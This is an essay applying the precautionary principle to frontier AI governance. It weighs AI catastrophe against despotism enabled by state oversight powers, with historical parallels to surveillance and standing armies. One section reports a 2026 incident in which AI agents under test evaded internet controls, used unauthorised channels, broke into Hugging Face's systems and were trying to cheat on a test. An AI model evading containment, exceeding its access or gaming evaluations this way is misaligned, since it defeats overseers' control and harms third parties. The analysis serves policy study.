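# Precautionary reasoning when both frontier AI and the powers to control it could be catastrophic

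## The two risks and the meaning of precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting on a serious danger before the evidence about it is complete. Lawyers, diplomats and campaigners developed it for environmental threats such as pollution, and its popular form is "better safe than sorry". The rules are easiest to follow when only inaction is dangerous and caution costs only money. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, is a harder case. Leaving it unregulated could be catastrophic, and so could the powers a state would need to regulate it.

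Suppose a legislature sets up an agency with a stop-and-inspect power, meaning it may inspect any data centre above a set size and order a company to halt a training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. Size is a rough proxy for danger. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, note that frontier systems typically rest on a model trained with large amounts of data and computing resources, which is a reason to start with big data centres. But they define frontier AI by what it can do and set no fixed threshold of computing power, because the boundary moves with technical progress and with the tools and permissions that people give a model. The agency would therefore visit some harmless sites and could miss a dangerous small one.

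The lawmakers want to prevent an AI catastrophe, meaning mass death or a permanent loss of human control caused by AI systems or their misuse. They argue that a company can create a dangerous system in its own data centre well before it sells anything, so a law that applies only at the point of sale may come too late. Inspectors who can enter the data centre learn of a training run while it is still under way. A halt order then keeps the system from becoming more capable while the company and the agency work out what it can already do.

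A government that wants to choose who may build AI, and for what, could use the same statute to do so. Inspectors could tell ministers which firms are training which models. The agency could then halt a firm that had refused to build a surveillance tool, let a more compliant rival continue, and cite secret safety grounds for both decisions. After one or two such orders, the remaining firms would probably comply without being asked. If armies, police forces and ministries come to depend on frontier AI, a government that controls its builders also gains a hold over those institutions. In the extreme case, the result is entrenched despotism, meaning rule without consent that the ruled can no longer remove. Oversight powers, meaning any legal powers of the state to inspect, license, restrict or stop AI development, would have helped bring it about. The government would not need to amend the statute,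 and an outsider might struggle to identify when anyone broke it.

### What happened in 2026

Both stories are speculative in their later steps. The early steps are less so.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. The agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's servers. A research model for internal use only did most of this, so a rule about products on sale would not have applied to it. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and described the agents' conduct as dangerous actions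 "that no human directed".

Outside researchers checked part of this account. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title, about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had placed in separate sandboxes, used the unsanctioned message board, and 700 joined the attack. The researchers took no payment. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour but not the extent of the security compromise or the quality of the safeguards, so the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's account of the damage and the repairs.

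The incident was a long way from an AI catastrophe. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, and Greenblatt found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But the incident does support one premise of the argument for catastrophic risk, that capable systems can get past technical controls without being told to. It gives mixed evidence on whether inspection would help. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know what those signs meant. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to its own agents. An outside inspector might have asked the right question in June, but would have had less information than OpenAI's staff, who had full access and still did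 not connect the signs.

OpenAI added that it was tightening its safeguards partly because of the capabilities of its next model, Astra, and that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable. In December, the US Office of the National Cyber Director, National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint statement on what frontier models can do in cryptography. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weaken the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies did not name the affected systems and saw no immediate, widespread threat, but they expect criminals and hostile states to obtain such capabilities.

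The closest parallel to a halt order by the state came on 12 June, when the US government ordered Anthropic, another leading AI company, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., covered foreign nationals inside the United States and on the company's own staff, and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had relied on national security export controls, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known American use of such authority in this way. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls (quoted in Willison 2026).

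Calling the order an abuse would require further argument. Anthropic understood the government to be worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, which a safety agency should worry about. The order was also temporary, and it restricted access but not training. Still, the government showed that it could take a frontier model off the market within hours, using powers that Congress had not written for that purpose, on grounds that the company says it never saw in detail.

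The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is more contentious because it was openly about what AI is for. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic would not drop its contractual limits. In March the government declared the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, which allowed it to forbid government contractors to use Anthropic's products (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic sued over both designations, and the courts split. In August, a judge in California found "unlawful retaliation" in one case (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of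 Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court's majority held that the order had nothing to do with Anthropic's public advocacy, that the Pentagon issued it because Anthropic had refused a contract term, and that a supplier can be a risk without any hostile intent. A buyer may surely decline a product whose terms of use rule out what the buyer needs. The majority also accepted that the Pentagon had skipped procedures the statute requires, but treated the lapse as harmless. Two courts reviewing the same facts and record under different statutes thus gave opposite accounts of why the government had acted. A court reviewing an order under the stop-and-inspect power would face the same problem, since an honest safety order and a punishment can look alike on paper.

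The case is still open. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported on 18 November that the government had asked the full appeals court not to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects that the court will probably rehear it. Two days after the filing, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was still a risk because it would not do "the things that we need them to do" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026, a repost that draws on CNBC). His remark fits the contract and coercion readings of the dispute about equally well.

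The Super Intelligence Force is weaker evidence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that President Trump chose Clayton to lead this new body in October. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, it must report within 120 days and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". It is therefore a coordinating body with no new legal power, under a president who argues against strict regulation. iDNES.cz's Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (4 December 2026) describes a scheme that still relies on self-regulation, with AI companies promising to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

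Yet the lines of authority are getting shorter. Clayton's panel answers to the president and his chief of staff, and Michael is one of its leaders. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that the department's lawyers should notify the task force, when it asks, before they seek charges in matters involving AI. A government that later wanted to play favourites would already have some of the means to do so. Nothing on record suggests that anyone set up these arrangements for that purpose.

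### From Vorsorgeprinzip to Wingspread

Much of the law deals with harm by making those responsible pay for it afterwards. Stone's *Is There a Precautionary Principle?* (2001) lists the conditions under which this works well: victims can identify who harmed them, bring them to court, prove them liable and collect payment. An AI catastrophe fails the last condition, because no company can compensate for mass death. Entrenched despotism fails the second, because its subjects have no court that could try the ruler. When liability after the fact cannot work, the remaining option is to act beforehand on whatever evidence there is.

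People often pay more than their expected loss to avoid a risk. Stone imagines the owner of a $200,000 house on a hillside where fires are common. Experience tables put her expected loss at $200 a year, but she dislikes the risk and would pay $250 to be rid of it. The extra $50 is the price of her caution. She can calculate it because the tables exist. Stone points out that new technologies have no such history, so nobody can be confident of having listed all the outcomes, let alone of knowing their odds. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh make a similar point about catastrophic AI risks, whose triggering conditions "remain insufficiently understood".

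The precautionary principle is an attempt to extend the homeowner's caution to risks that have no actuarial tables. It is usually traced to the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which Stone translates as the "principle of prior care and worry". Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, dates its role in German environmental policy to the mid-1970s. Stone mentions a tradition that places its origin in German democratic socialism in the 1930s, but doubts that the idea needs an inventor, since the law encouraged care long before the term existed. The two dates may not conflict, since an idea can be decades older than the policy that adopts it.

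From there it moved into international texts, whose wording differs in important ways. In the World Charter for Nature of 1982, the United Nations General Assembly declared that activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. Stone objects that nobody ever fully understands them, so the sentence, read literally, would require everyone to stop everything. In the more careful Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation.

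The Wingspread Statement, written in 1998 at a meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists in Racine, Wisconsin, dropped both of Rio's qualifiers by covering any threat of harm to health or the environment and not mentioning cost. It also requires "the proponent of the activity, rather than the public" to prove its case. The European Commission adopted the principle in February 2000. By then versions of it were widespread; Sunstein cites a count of at least fourteen international documents. In *Precautions & nature* (2008), Sunstein put the number of definitions at twenty or more, not all compatible, and arranged them on a continuum from weak to strong.

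The weak precautionary principle says that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off protective measures. Rio is the standard example. The principle rules out one excuse for doing nothing but doesn't settle whether to act or how much to spend. It allows a legislature to create the stop-and-inspect power although nobody can say how likely an AI catastrophe is, and to limit the agency by statute although nobody can show that a future government would abuse it. Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could object to the weak version. Stone objects that it settles little, because practically nobody in these debates demands full certainty, and they disagree about how much to do given what people do and do not know.

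The strong precautionary principle requires the state to restrict any activity that might cause serious harm until someone shows that it is safe. Wingspread comes close to it. In the example, a company may not begin a large training run until it has satisfied the agency, and an agency in doubt must refuse. This gives real guidance if one considers only the training run, but Sunstein's best-known objection is that a strong principle also applies to the risks of regulating and so forbids every option. Stone raises a different problem with the principle. Suppose an activity has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of environmental damage, so the expected damage is $10,000, and its expected net benefit, all risks included, is $10 million. Advocates who speak of "sufficient evidence" of "unacceptable harm" have not said whether the principle forbids this activity, because they have not specified how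 much evidence is sufficient or how much harm is unacceptable.

### Five terms for the example

A *target risk* is the risk that lawmakers adopt a measure to reduce. A *countervailing risk* is one that the measure creates or increases. For the stop-and-inspect power, the target risk is AI catastrophe and the countervailing risk is entrenched despotism. The labels depend on the measure under discussion, not on which danger is worse. If the legislature were debating a constitutional ban on agencies with this power, despotism would be the target risk and AI catastrophe the countervailing one.

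The *burden of proof* determines which side loses if the evidence is not good enough. Suppose the inspectors find a run and nobody can tell whether the finished model would be dangerous. The run stops if the company bears the burden and continues if the agency does. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. If the agency bears the burden, it will halt many runs on reasonable suspicion that it would have to allow if it needed near-certainty. Stone found this standard missing from the strong principle, and changing it can matter as much as shifting the burden.

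A *default* is what happens when the evidence does not settle the matter. An *asymmetric default* is a standing rule that favours one side in all such cases, such as "training continues unless the agency proves danger" or "training waits until the company proves safety". If a legislature never creates the agency, then by default companies train what they like and ministers have no stop-and-inspect power to misuse.

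## Why a strong precautionary principle forbids every option

A legislature that applied the strong precautionary principle to data centres would create the agency and give it the stop-and-inspect power. If it then applied the principle to its own bill, it would have to vote the bill down. In 2003, Sunstein used conflicts of this kind to argue that the strong principle gives no advice, because anyone who applies it consistently must reject regulation, inaction and "everything in between".

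### The argument, premise by premise

Sunstein reads the strong principle as a demand for regulation wherever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He takes care not to make it absurd. A lone unsupported warning does not count, because a risk must have some scientific plausibility before the principle applies. But the threshold is low, and any risk that passes it creates something like a presumption in favour of strict controls. For the stop-and-inspect power, the argument runs as follows:

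1. The state must restrict any course of action that might plausibly cause serious harm, until someone shows that it is safe.
2. Letting companies train frontier AI without oversight might plausibly cause an AI catastrophe.
3. Giving an agency the stop-and-inspect power might plausibly help to bring about entrenched despotism.
4. At present nobody can show that either course is safe.
5. So the state must restrict both courses, which it cannot do, because refusing one means taking the other.

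The strong principle also rejects compromises, because nobody can show that they reduce either danger to a safe level. An agency that could inspect data centres but not halt a run, for example, would leave much of the danger from AI in place and still give ministers information they could misuse.

A defender of the principle could deny that it applies to legislation. The Wingspread Statement uses the words "activity" and "proponent", which suggest a factory and its owner. On that reading, companies must prove that their activities are safe, and legislatures need not. This would avoid the paralysis, but it would also abandon the reason for the principle. If the threat of serious harm justifies action on incomplete evidence, it should not matter whether a company or a ministry would cause the harm. Precaution about governments is also an old idea. Vermeule's *Precautionary Constitutionalism*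 traces it to the Antifederalists, who opposed the US Constitution in the 1780s.

Doing nothing counts as a course of action. A legislature that has heard the evidence and votes against the agency has made a choice with foreseeable effects. Supporters of precaution can hardly deny this, since they often complain that governments did too little about asbestos or tobacco until it was too late.

A more familiar criticism of the principle is that it costs too much, because a society that spends heavily on every improbable hazard will soon be poor. Sunstein thinks this criticism is incomplete, because if poverty is dangerous, the principle should demand precautions against poverty as well. The cost problem is therefore another case of the same conflict, which he develops with figures.

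### Arsenic in drinking water

The Clinton administration sought to lower the US standard for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, the old standard might have led to more than 100 deaths a year. The new one would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives. Since nobody could show that 50 parts per billion was safe, the strong principle seems to require the stricter limit.

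But the stricter limit had dangers of its own. Christine Todd Whitman, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency, said that arsenic occurred naturally at 700 parts per billion or more in parts of the West and Midwest. She said the cost of removing it had forced some water companies to close, and their customers had dug private wells with even worse water.

The expense might also kill people by making them poorer. Sunstein cites one estimate of a life lost for every $7.25 million of regulatory spending and another of one for every $15 million. At those rates, spending $200 million a year would cause between 13 and 28 deaths annually. If the number of lives saved were near the bottom of its estimated range, the rule would kill more people than it saved. Sunstein does not endorse these estimates and notes that other researchers dispute them, but the strong principle does not require undisputed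 evidence. Anyone who invokes it against arsenic because of a worst case must let others invoke it against the regulation for the same reason.

He describes other ways a precaution can do harm. Slow approval of medicines protects patients from badly tested drugs but also keeps good drugs from them. A ban on nuclear power may increase the use of coal. In these cases the harm comes from what people lose or what they turn to instead. The stop-and-inspect power is more directly dangerous because the regulator itself would do the damage, using the same order it would use to prevent an accident.

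The arsenic case is also easier because the benefits and dangers both consist largely of lives, so a regulator can compare them, if only roughly. Legislators weighing AI catastrophe against entrenched despotism have no agreed figures for either and no obvious common unit. Sunstein is surely right that they must look at both, but doing so will help them less than it helps a water regulator.

In the early 2000s, Europe was more precautionary than the United States about hormones in beef but less precautionary about mad cow disease. He also thinks that asking which society is more cautious is a poor question, because no society can logically be highly precautionary about every risk.

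### Why the principle seems to give an answer

In 1993 parents in New York City demanded that the schools remove asbestos insulation, although experts thought the danger to children was tiny. The parents turned against removal when they learned that it would close the schools for weeks, though the asbestos was no safer than before. Sunstein, who takes the example from Howard Margolis, thinks the precautionary principle seems useful for the same reason removal first seemed obvious, because people see only one side of the tradeoff. He names five psychological mechanisms that can hide the other side. The experiments behind these mechanisms did not deal with AI or state power, so applying them here is conjecture.

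Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain, can make people overlook one of the two dangers. In the classic experiments, people who had received a coffee mug or a chocolate bar valued it much more than people who had not. People judge losses and gains against the present state of affairs. Companies now train models without asking permission, so a halt order takes something visible away from them, while nobody experiences an averted catastrophe as a gain. Loss aversion therefore makes people overlook the danger AI poses. If an agency with the power to issue such orders had existed for ten years, abolishing it would feel like losing a protection, and loss aversion would make people overlook the danger the agency poses. People also accept familiar risks more readily than new ones, and government inspection and licensing are more familiar than autonomous AI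 agents.

People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Purchases of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake, then fall as memories fade. The July attack on Hugging Face is an easy example of the danger from AI to remember, with a date, a victim and many culprits, while the slow growth of official discretion has produced no example as memorable. In a country that has recently lived under a dictator, abuses of official power would come to mind more easily. Sunstein gives a similar contrast for nuclear power, which alarmed Americans after the Three Mile Island accident but worried the French less, because they relied on it heavily and had no such experience.

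Strong feelings can lead people to disregard probability. In an experiment that Sunstein reports, Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a bad outcome. The median answer for avoiding a $20 loss was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For avoiding a painful but harmless electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. People who vividly imagine human extinction, or a secret police that nobody can ever dismiss, may react in the same way, treating the outcome they fear as nearly certain and ignoring another that may be just as likely. It can still be rational to care about small probabilities, and Sunstein says that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention.

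Trust in nature fits the example least well. Many people assume that nature is benign and that danger comes from human interference, but one study attributes 1,265 cancer deaths a year in England to ionising radiation, only 25 of them from human sources. AI companies and government agencies are both human creations, but people can still treat one arrangement as the natural one. Someone who thinks of the market as what happens when nobody interferes will look for danger in the agency and may miss the danger from AI, while someone who thinks of advanced AI as an unnatural intrusion may miss the danger from the agency.

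The last of these is what Sunstein calls system neglect, the habit of changing one part of a system and expecting the rest to stay the same. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to choose policies to improve life in a simulated region, and a computer calculated the effects over decades. Many participants, including highly educated professionals, caused disasters, for instance by increasing the number of cattle without foreseeing overgrazing. The few who succeeded either saw the full set of effects at once or took small, reversible steps.

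A legislature makes the same mistake if it creates the agency and assumes that ministers' aims and companies' willingness to refuse them will stay the same. Opponents of the agency are also wrong if they assume that the state will have no control over AI without it. The June export-control order against Anthropic, for example, did not require a data-centre inspectorate. After a serious accident, a government without a suitable statute might use emergency powers that are broader than the stop-and-inspect power and have fewer limits.

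A person who fears only one of the dangers could still be right. Sunstein, for example, says that the facts seem to justify aggressive controls on greenhouse gases. But he argues that the justification has to come from the facts, because the principle would forbid the alternatives too.

### Cheneyism and Snowdenism

The argument over mass surveillance is closer to the AI case than arsenic is, because in both the protection against one danger is a power of the state. Two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, US Vice President Dick Cheney learned that a former chairman of Pakistan's atomic energy commission had met Osama bin Laden shortly before the attacks. The London Review of Books' review of Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* opens with this briefing. The journalist Ron Suskind later reported Cheney's conclusion that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping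 al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government should respond as if it were a certainty.

Defenders of surveillance sometimes invoked the precautionary principle by name. In Cato Unbound's *The Precautionary Principle* (2010), a contributor wanted to apply it to terrorism. A critic had objected that the number of surveillance warrants far exceeded any plausible number of terrorist sympathisers in the United States, and the contributor replied that nobody should expect the two numbers to match. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked documents that showed how far the agency's surveillance reached, and many people concluded that the programmes were themselves the danger.

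Sunstein (2016) argues in *Beyond Cheneyism and Snowdenism* that supporters and opponents of surveillance each have their own precautionary principle. Supporters accept wide monitoring to prevent loss of life because they think it is better to be safe than sorry. Opponents want safeguards against what they regard as unacceptable risks to privacy and liberty. In his view, each principle draws attention to only some of the risks.

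He had dealt with the question in practice as a member of the presidential group that reviewed American surveillance after the leaks. In *Managing risks the right way*, a Korea JoongAng Daily column written the week of the group's report, he said that a precautionary principle "forbids the very steps that it requires". He listed dangers that a purely precautionary case for surveillance leaves out, including damage to public trust, abuse by a future government, a chilling effect on journalists and their sources, less cooperation from foreign allies, and customers leaving communications companies they no longer trusted.

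He would replace it with risk management, which usually means weighing costs against benefits. He concedes that both are often hard to specify in national security, and the 2016 essay offers four tools for those cases.

Break-even analysis calculates how large a measure's benefits must be to justify its costs. This can settle whether the measure is justified if someone can set a minimum or maximum for the benefits. For the stop-and-inspect power, legislators would have to say how much the power must reduce the chance of AI catastrophe to justify the added chance of entrenched despotism.

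The advice to avoid gratuitous costs is less demanding. Harvard Law School's *The Price Is Right* gives Sunstein's example of a regulation that may save a few lives at a cost of more than a billion dollars. A law that let inspectors copy the private data of a company's customers would gratuitously invade their privacy, because inspectors can probably find out whether a training run is under way without that data. A legislature could remove that provision without deciding which catastrophe is worse.

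A ban on illicit grounds forbids using a power for certain reasons, such as punishing speech or prying into private lives. The Harvard Law School article mentions surveillance of people because of their political views. Under a similar ban, the agency could not halt a training run because a company had refused to build a surveillance tool. A court would have to determine the agency's real motive, which proved hard in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

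The remaining tool is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein would use it to eliminate, or make less likely, "the very worst of the worst-case scenarios". But he says it faces particular challenges when the goods at stake are incommensurable, meaning they have no common scale. This is probably because maximin needs a ranking of the worst outcomes. If both outcomes are deaths, they can be ranked by counting, but maximin cannot choose between a massacre and the loss of liberty until somebody has ranked them by other means.

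Some of these catastrophes are easier to rank than others. Many people would consider everyone's death worse than a despotism under which billions live on. But an AI catastrophe could also leave people alive and permanently without control, and it is much less clear that this would be worse than permanent subjection to a human ruler. Lawmakers can improve the law by avoiding needless burdens and banning illicit grounds for decisions without answering that question, but break-even analysis and maximin both require an answer.

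### Whether a narrower principle escapes

Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein picked too blunt a rule. Neil Manson's *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) distinguishes three parts of the principle that they can change, which are the kind of damage, the evidence that must connect an activity with that damage, and the remedy. If the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough evidence, Manson argues, the principle defeats itself, because one can always imagine a catastrophe that the remedy would cause. He compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The problem with the wager is that one can imagine other gods who would punish that belief.

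Clarke (2005), in *Future technologies, dystopic futures and the precautionary principle*, applies the objection to proposals to halt or restrict research in AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. He agrees with Sunstein and Manson that any version of the principle strong enough to support significant restrictions leads to contradictory recommendations. He adds that weaker versions avoid the contradictions but do not appear strong enough to support restrictions. If he is right, the principle cannot help with a decision about the agency.

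Sunstein's verdict on weak versions is correct if they are used alone, because they remove only one excuse for delay. They can still be modestly useful. Sunstein cites a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until people were sure that it was a problem. He also suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm might justify research, stronger evidence a duty to inform the public, and still stronger evidence regulatory controls.

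A legislature could follow such a scale for AI, starting with research on dangerous capabilities, then requiring companies to report large training runs, and finally allowing halt orders. It could follow another for abuse of power, starting with published figures on the agency's orders, then court review, and finally a ban on halt orders. The two scales are compatible in their early steps but conflict at the final one, so the weak principle helps least with halt orders, the part of the power that people will fight over.

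Precaution can also be defended as a practical way to correct for bias. People neglect the distant future and are too optimistic about their own chances, so a rule that favours safety may improve policy. Sunstein accepts this for some settings but points out that people may be neglecting the interests on both sides. That seems true here, since most voters probably give little thought to either a permanent loss of control to machines or a permanent dictatorship.

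Martin Peterson makes a more formal objection in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He examines a precautionary rule for choosing between acts that may have fatal outcomes, which says that if those outcomes are equally bad, one should prefer the act less likely to lead to one. He proves that versions of the precautionary principle cannot meet all the conditions he thinks any reasonable decision rule should meet. This is largely because he holds that a good enough improvement elsewhere can make up for some small increase in the chance of death, whereas the precautionary rule puts avoiding death ahead of everything else.

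Someone who believes that survival should have absolute priority can reject Peterson's condition about trade-offs. His result is also a different problem from paralysis. The rule he attacks would give a clear instruction in the AI case if people knew which catastrophe was more likely and agreed that the two were equally bad, but they do neither.

Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), and Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), offer the most serious attempts to narrow the principle. Gardiner confines it to realistic threats and to the special conditions under which he thinks maximin is a reasonable rule. Requiring threats to be realistic is a good answer to Manson's imaginary catastrophes but a weaker one to Sunstein, who had already excluded scientifically implausible risks. How well it answers Sunstein depends largely on how much higher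 Gardiner's threshold is than Sunstein's low one.

Steel adds a requirement of consistency, under which a version of the principle cannot justify a precaution that the same version would condemn. Among the precautions that pass, he favours the less costly ones. The arsenic case shows how the principle, followed in this way, does give guidance. If a harm counts only when the evidence for it is stronger than a disputed statistical estimate, the deaths supposedly caused by regulatory spending don't count. The problem of private wells still does, because Whitman could point to actual closures. The legislature would then need a precaution without that side effect, perhaps a stricter limit combined with money for small water companies.

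For the stop-and-inspect power, the result depends on where the legislature sets the evidence threshold. If it requires a plausible mechanism whose early steps have already been observed, the risks from frontier AI and from the powers to control it both qualify. The attack on Hugging Face is such a step for the first risk, and the June order against Anthropic is one for the second.

Suppose instead that the legislature requires historical precedent. There has never been an AI catastrophe, but there have been many dictatorships, although none used AI oversight to make itself permanent. If the legislature accepts those dictatorships as precedents, only the danger of despotism meets the standard, and the principle forbids the agency. If it relied on laboratory tests and expert forecasts instead, it might find that only the danger from AI meets the standard, and the principle would then require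 the agency. Narrowing the principle ends the paralysis in these two cases, but the choice of evidence determines the result. That choice needs a justification, which neither Gardiner's minimum nor Steel's consistency requirement provides.

If both risks meet the threshold, consistency rules out the power in its original form, and the legislature has to look for a safer one. It might make every halt order lapse unless a court renews it. This improves on Sunstein's strong principle, which would reject the new design because some doubt remained. Here the remaining danger of abuse only has to fall below the threshold. But a halt order has to work against unwilling companies, and an agency that can stop one for good reasons can usually stop it for bad ones too, at least until a court steps in. Where the courts are weak, the danger may stay above the threshold however carefully the legislature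 drafts the law. The legislature would then have to accept a weaker agency or a higher threshold, and the precautionary principle gives it no reason to prefer either.

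## The same reasoning applied to the abuse of state power

In 1787 Americans had to decide whether their new national government could keep an army in peacetime. An army strong enough to defend the country might also be strong enough to subdue it, and neither supporters nor opponents could show that their proposal was safe. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule thinks disputes like this one anticipated the modern argument about precaution, with government as the danger instead of technology.

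In his *Introduction* (2012) to a journal issue on political risk, Vermeule distinguishes first-order risks, which come from technology, markets or nature, from second-order risks, which come from how a state designs its institutions, divides power among them and chooses its officials. An AI catastrophe is a first-order risk, and entrenched despotism is a second-order risk.

Vermeule finds that much American constitutional argument is precaution against second-order risks. The Antifederalist pamphleteer Brutus proposed the axiom that the people should never authorise their rulers to do anything that would injure the people if done. The axiom takes no account of how likely the injury is. David Hume advised constitution-makers to assume that every man is a knave. Vermeule takes this as a working assumption rather than a description of human nature. It makes sense if one bad official does more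 harm than one good official does good.

The other side reasoned in much the same way. At the Philadelphia Convention, Edmund Randolph opposed putting one person in charge of the executive because he thought it would grow into monarchy. James Wilson thought a single executive was the best safeguard against tyranny. John Marshall mocked the Antifederalists for thinking that the mere possibility of abuse was a conclusive argument against granting a power. Yet in 1819, as chief justice, he held that no state could tax a federal institution, because "the power to tax involves the power to destroy". Randolph and Wilson both feared tyranny but wanted opposite designs, so a precautionary attitude to despotism is not enough for a legislature to know which institution to fear.

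### The dispute over standing armies

The proposed constitution let Congress raise armies on the sole condition that it fund them for no more than two years at a time. The Antifederalists wanted a ban on standing armies in peacetime, perhaps with exceptions for small garrisons and imminent invasions. In *Brutus X*, published in January 1788, Brutus warned that rulers might use a large army to seize power, or that the army might overthrow the government that had raised it and install its own leader. He drew his evidence from history. In *Brutus VIII* he quoted a speech by the British politician Pulteney, who said that standing armies had cost all the neighbouring nations their liberty.

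Both dangers have a counterpart in the stop-and-inspect power. Ministers could turn the agency against their opponents. Its officials could also become hard for ministers to control, because they would have access to every large data centre and knowledge that nobody else in government had.

Alexander Hamilton accepted that armies threaten liberty, but in *The Federalist 8* (November 1787) he argued that rejecting the constitution would produce more of them. The union would break up into separate states or small confederacies, which would fight one another. The weaker ones would raise disciplined troops to match their neighbours and would strengthen their executives, since war expands executive power at the legislature's expense. The stronger ones would copy them, and soon every part of the country would have Europe's "engines of despotism". The people would go along with this because constant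 danger makes even a freedom-loving nation accept institutions that threaten its rights.

Hamilton's main evidence was Britain, which he thought had stayed free largely because it was an island with a strong navy and needed only a small army. He argued that a united America, an ocean away from Europe, could enjoy the same advantage. Where danger is constant, he wrote, people come to regard soldiers first as protectors and then as superiors. Supporters of an AI agency, as well as its opponents, should worry about the same effect. If incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face became routine, the agency would be in constant use and the public might stop questioning it. Preventing such incidents early might protect liberty, if the agency could do so without becoming a permanent emergency authority.

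A month later, in *Federalist 25*, Hamilton attacked the proposed ban. He argued that if it forbade only keeping up an army in peacetime, the government itself would have to decide when the danger had passed. If it also forbade raising one, the country could not prepare for an invasion until one had begun. In *Federalist 26* he concluded that it was "better to hazard the abuse of that confidence" than to endanger public safety by restricting the legislature.

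Hamilton's side won, and the federal government did not regularly keep a standing army until after the Civil War. Vermeule infers that the Antifederalists' stricter precautions were at least unnecessary. But one country's history is thin evidence, and Hamilton himself expected geography to provide much of the protection. Distance does not protect a country from frontier AI in its own data centres.

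### Four objections to constitutional precautions

Vermeule's *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, a chapter of his 2013 book *The Constitution of Risk*, sorts objections to constitutional precautions into four groups. He adapts three (futility, jeopardy and perversity) from the economist Albert Hirschman and adds a fourth, that remedies after the fact are enough. In the AI case, the equivalent precaution would be a constitutional ban on the stop-and-inspect power.

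A precaution is futile if the people it binds have every incentive to ignore it and nobody has an incentive to enforce it. Hamilton's example was Pennsylvania, whose bill of rights said that standing armies should not be kept up in peacetime. The state still decided to raise troops in peacetime because of disorder in one or two counties. Vermeule sees the same weakness in a modern proposal that courts should uphold a president's emergency measures only if a statute clearly authorises them. He argues that judges in a crisis know how little they understand about the threat, so they tend to find clear authority in whatever statute is available.

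A ban on the stop-and-inspect power might also fail after a serious accident, because a government can improvise, as the US government did with its June order against Anthropic. But that order did not cover training. Without inspectors, a government would often not know which training runs were under way, and it could not quickly build a competent inspectorate. A ban would therefore probably not stop improvised orders, but it could still deny ministers a steady supply of information about companies.

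Hamilton thought futile rules were harmful because every breach of a fundamental law, even a necessary one, weakens rulers' respect for the constitution and sets a precedent for breaches with less excuse. On this view, a legislature should not adopt a ban that it expects to break.

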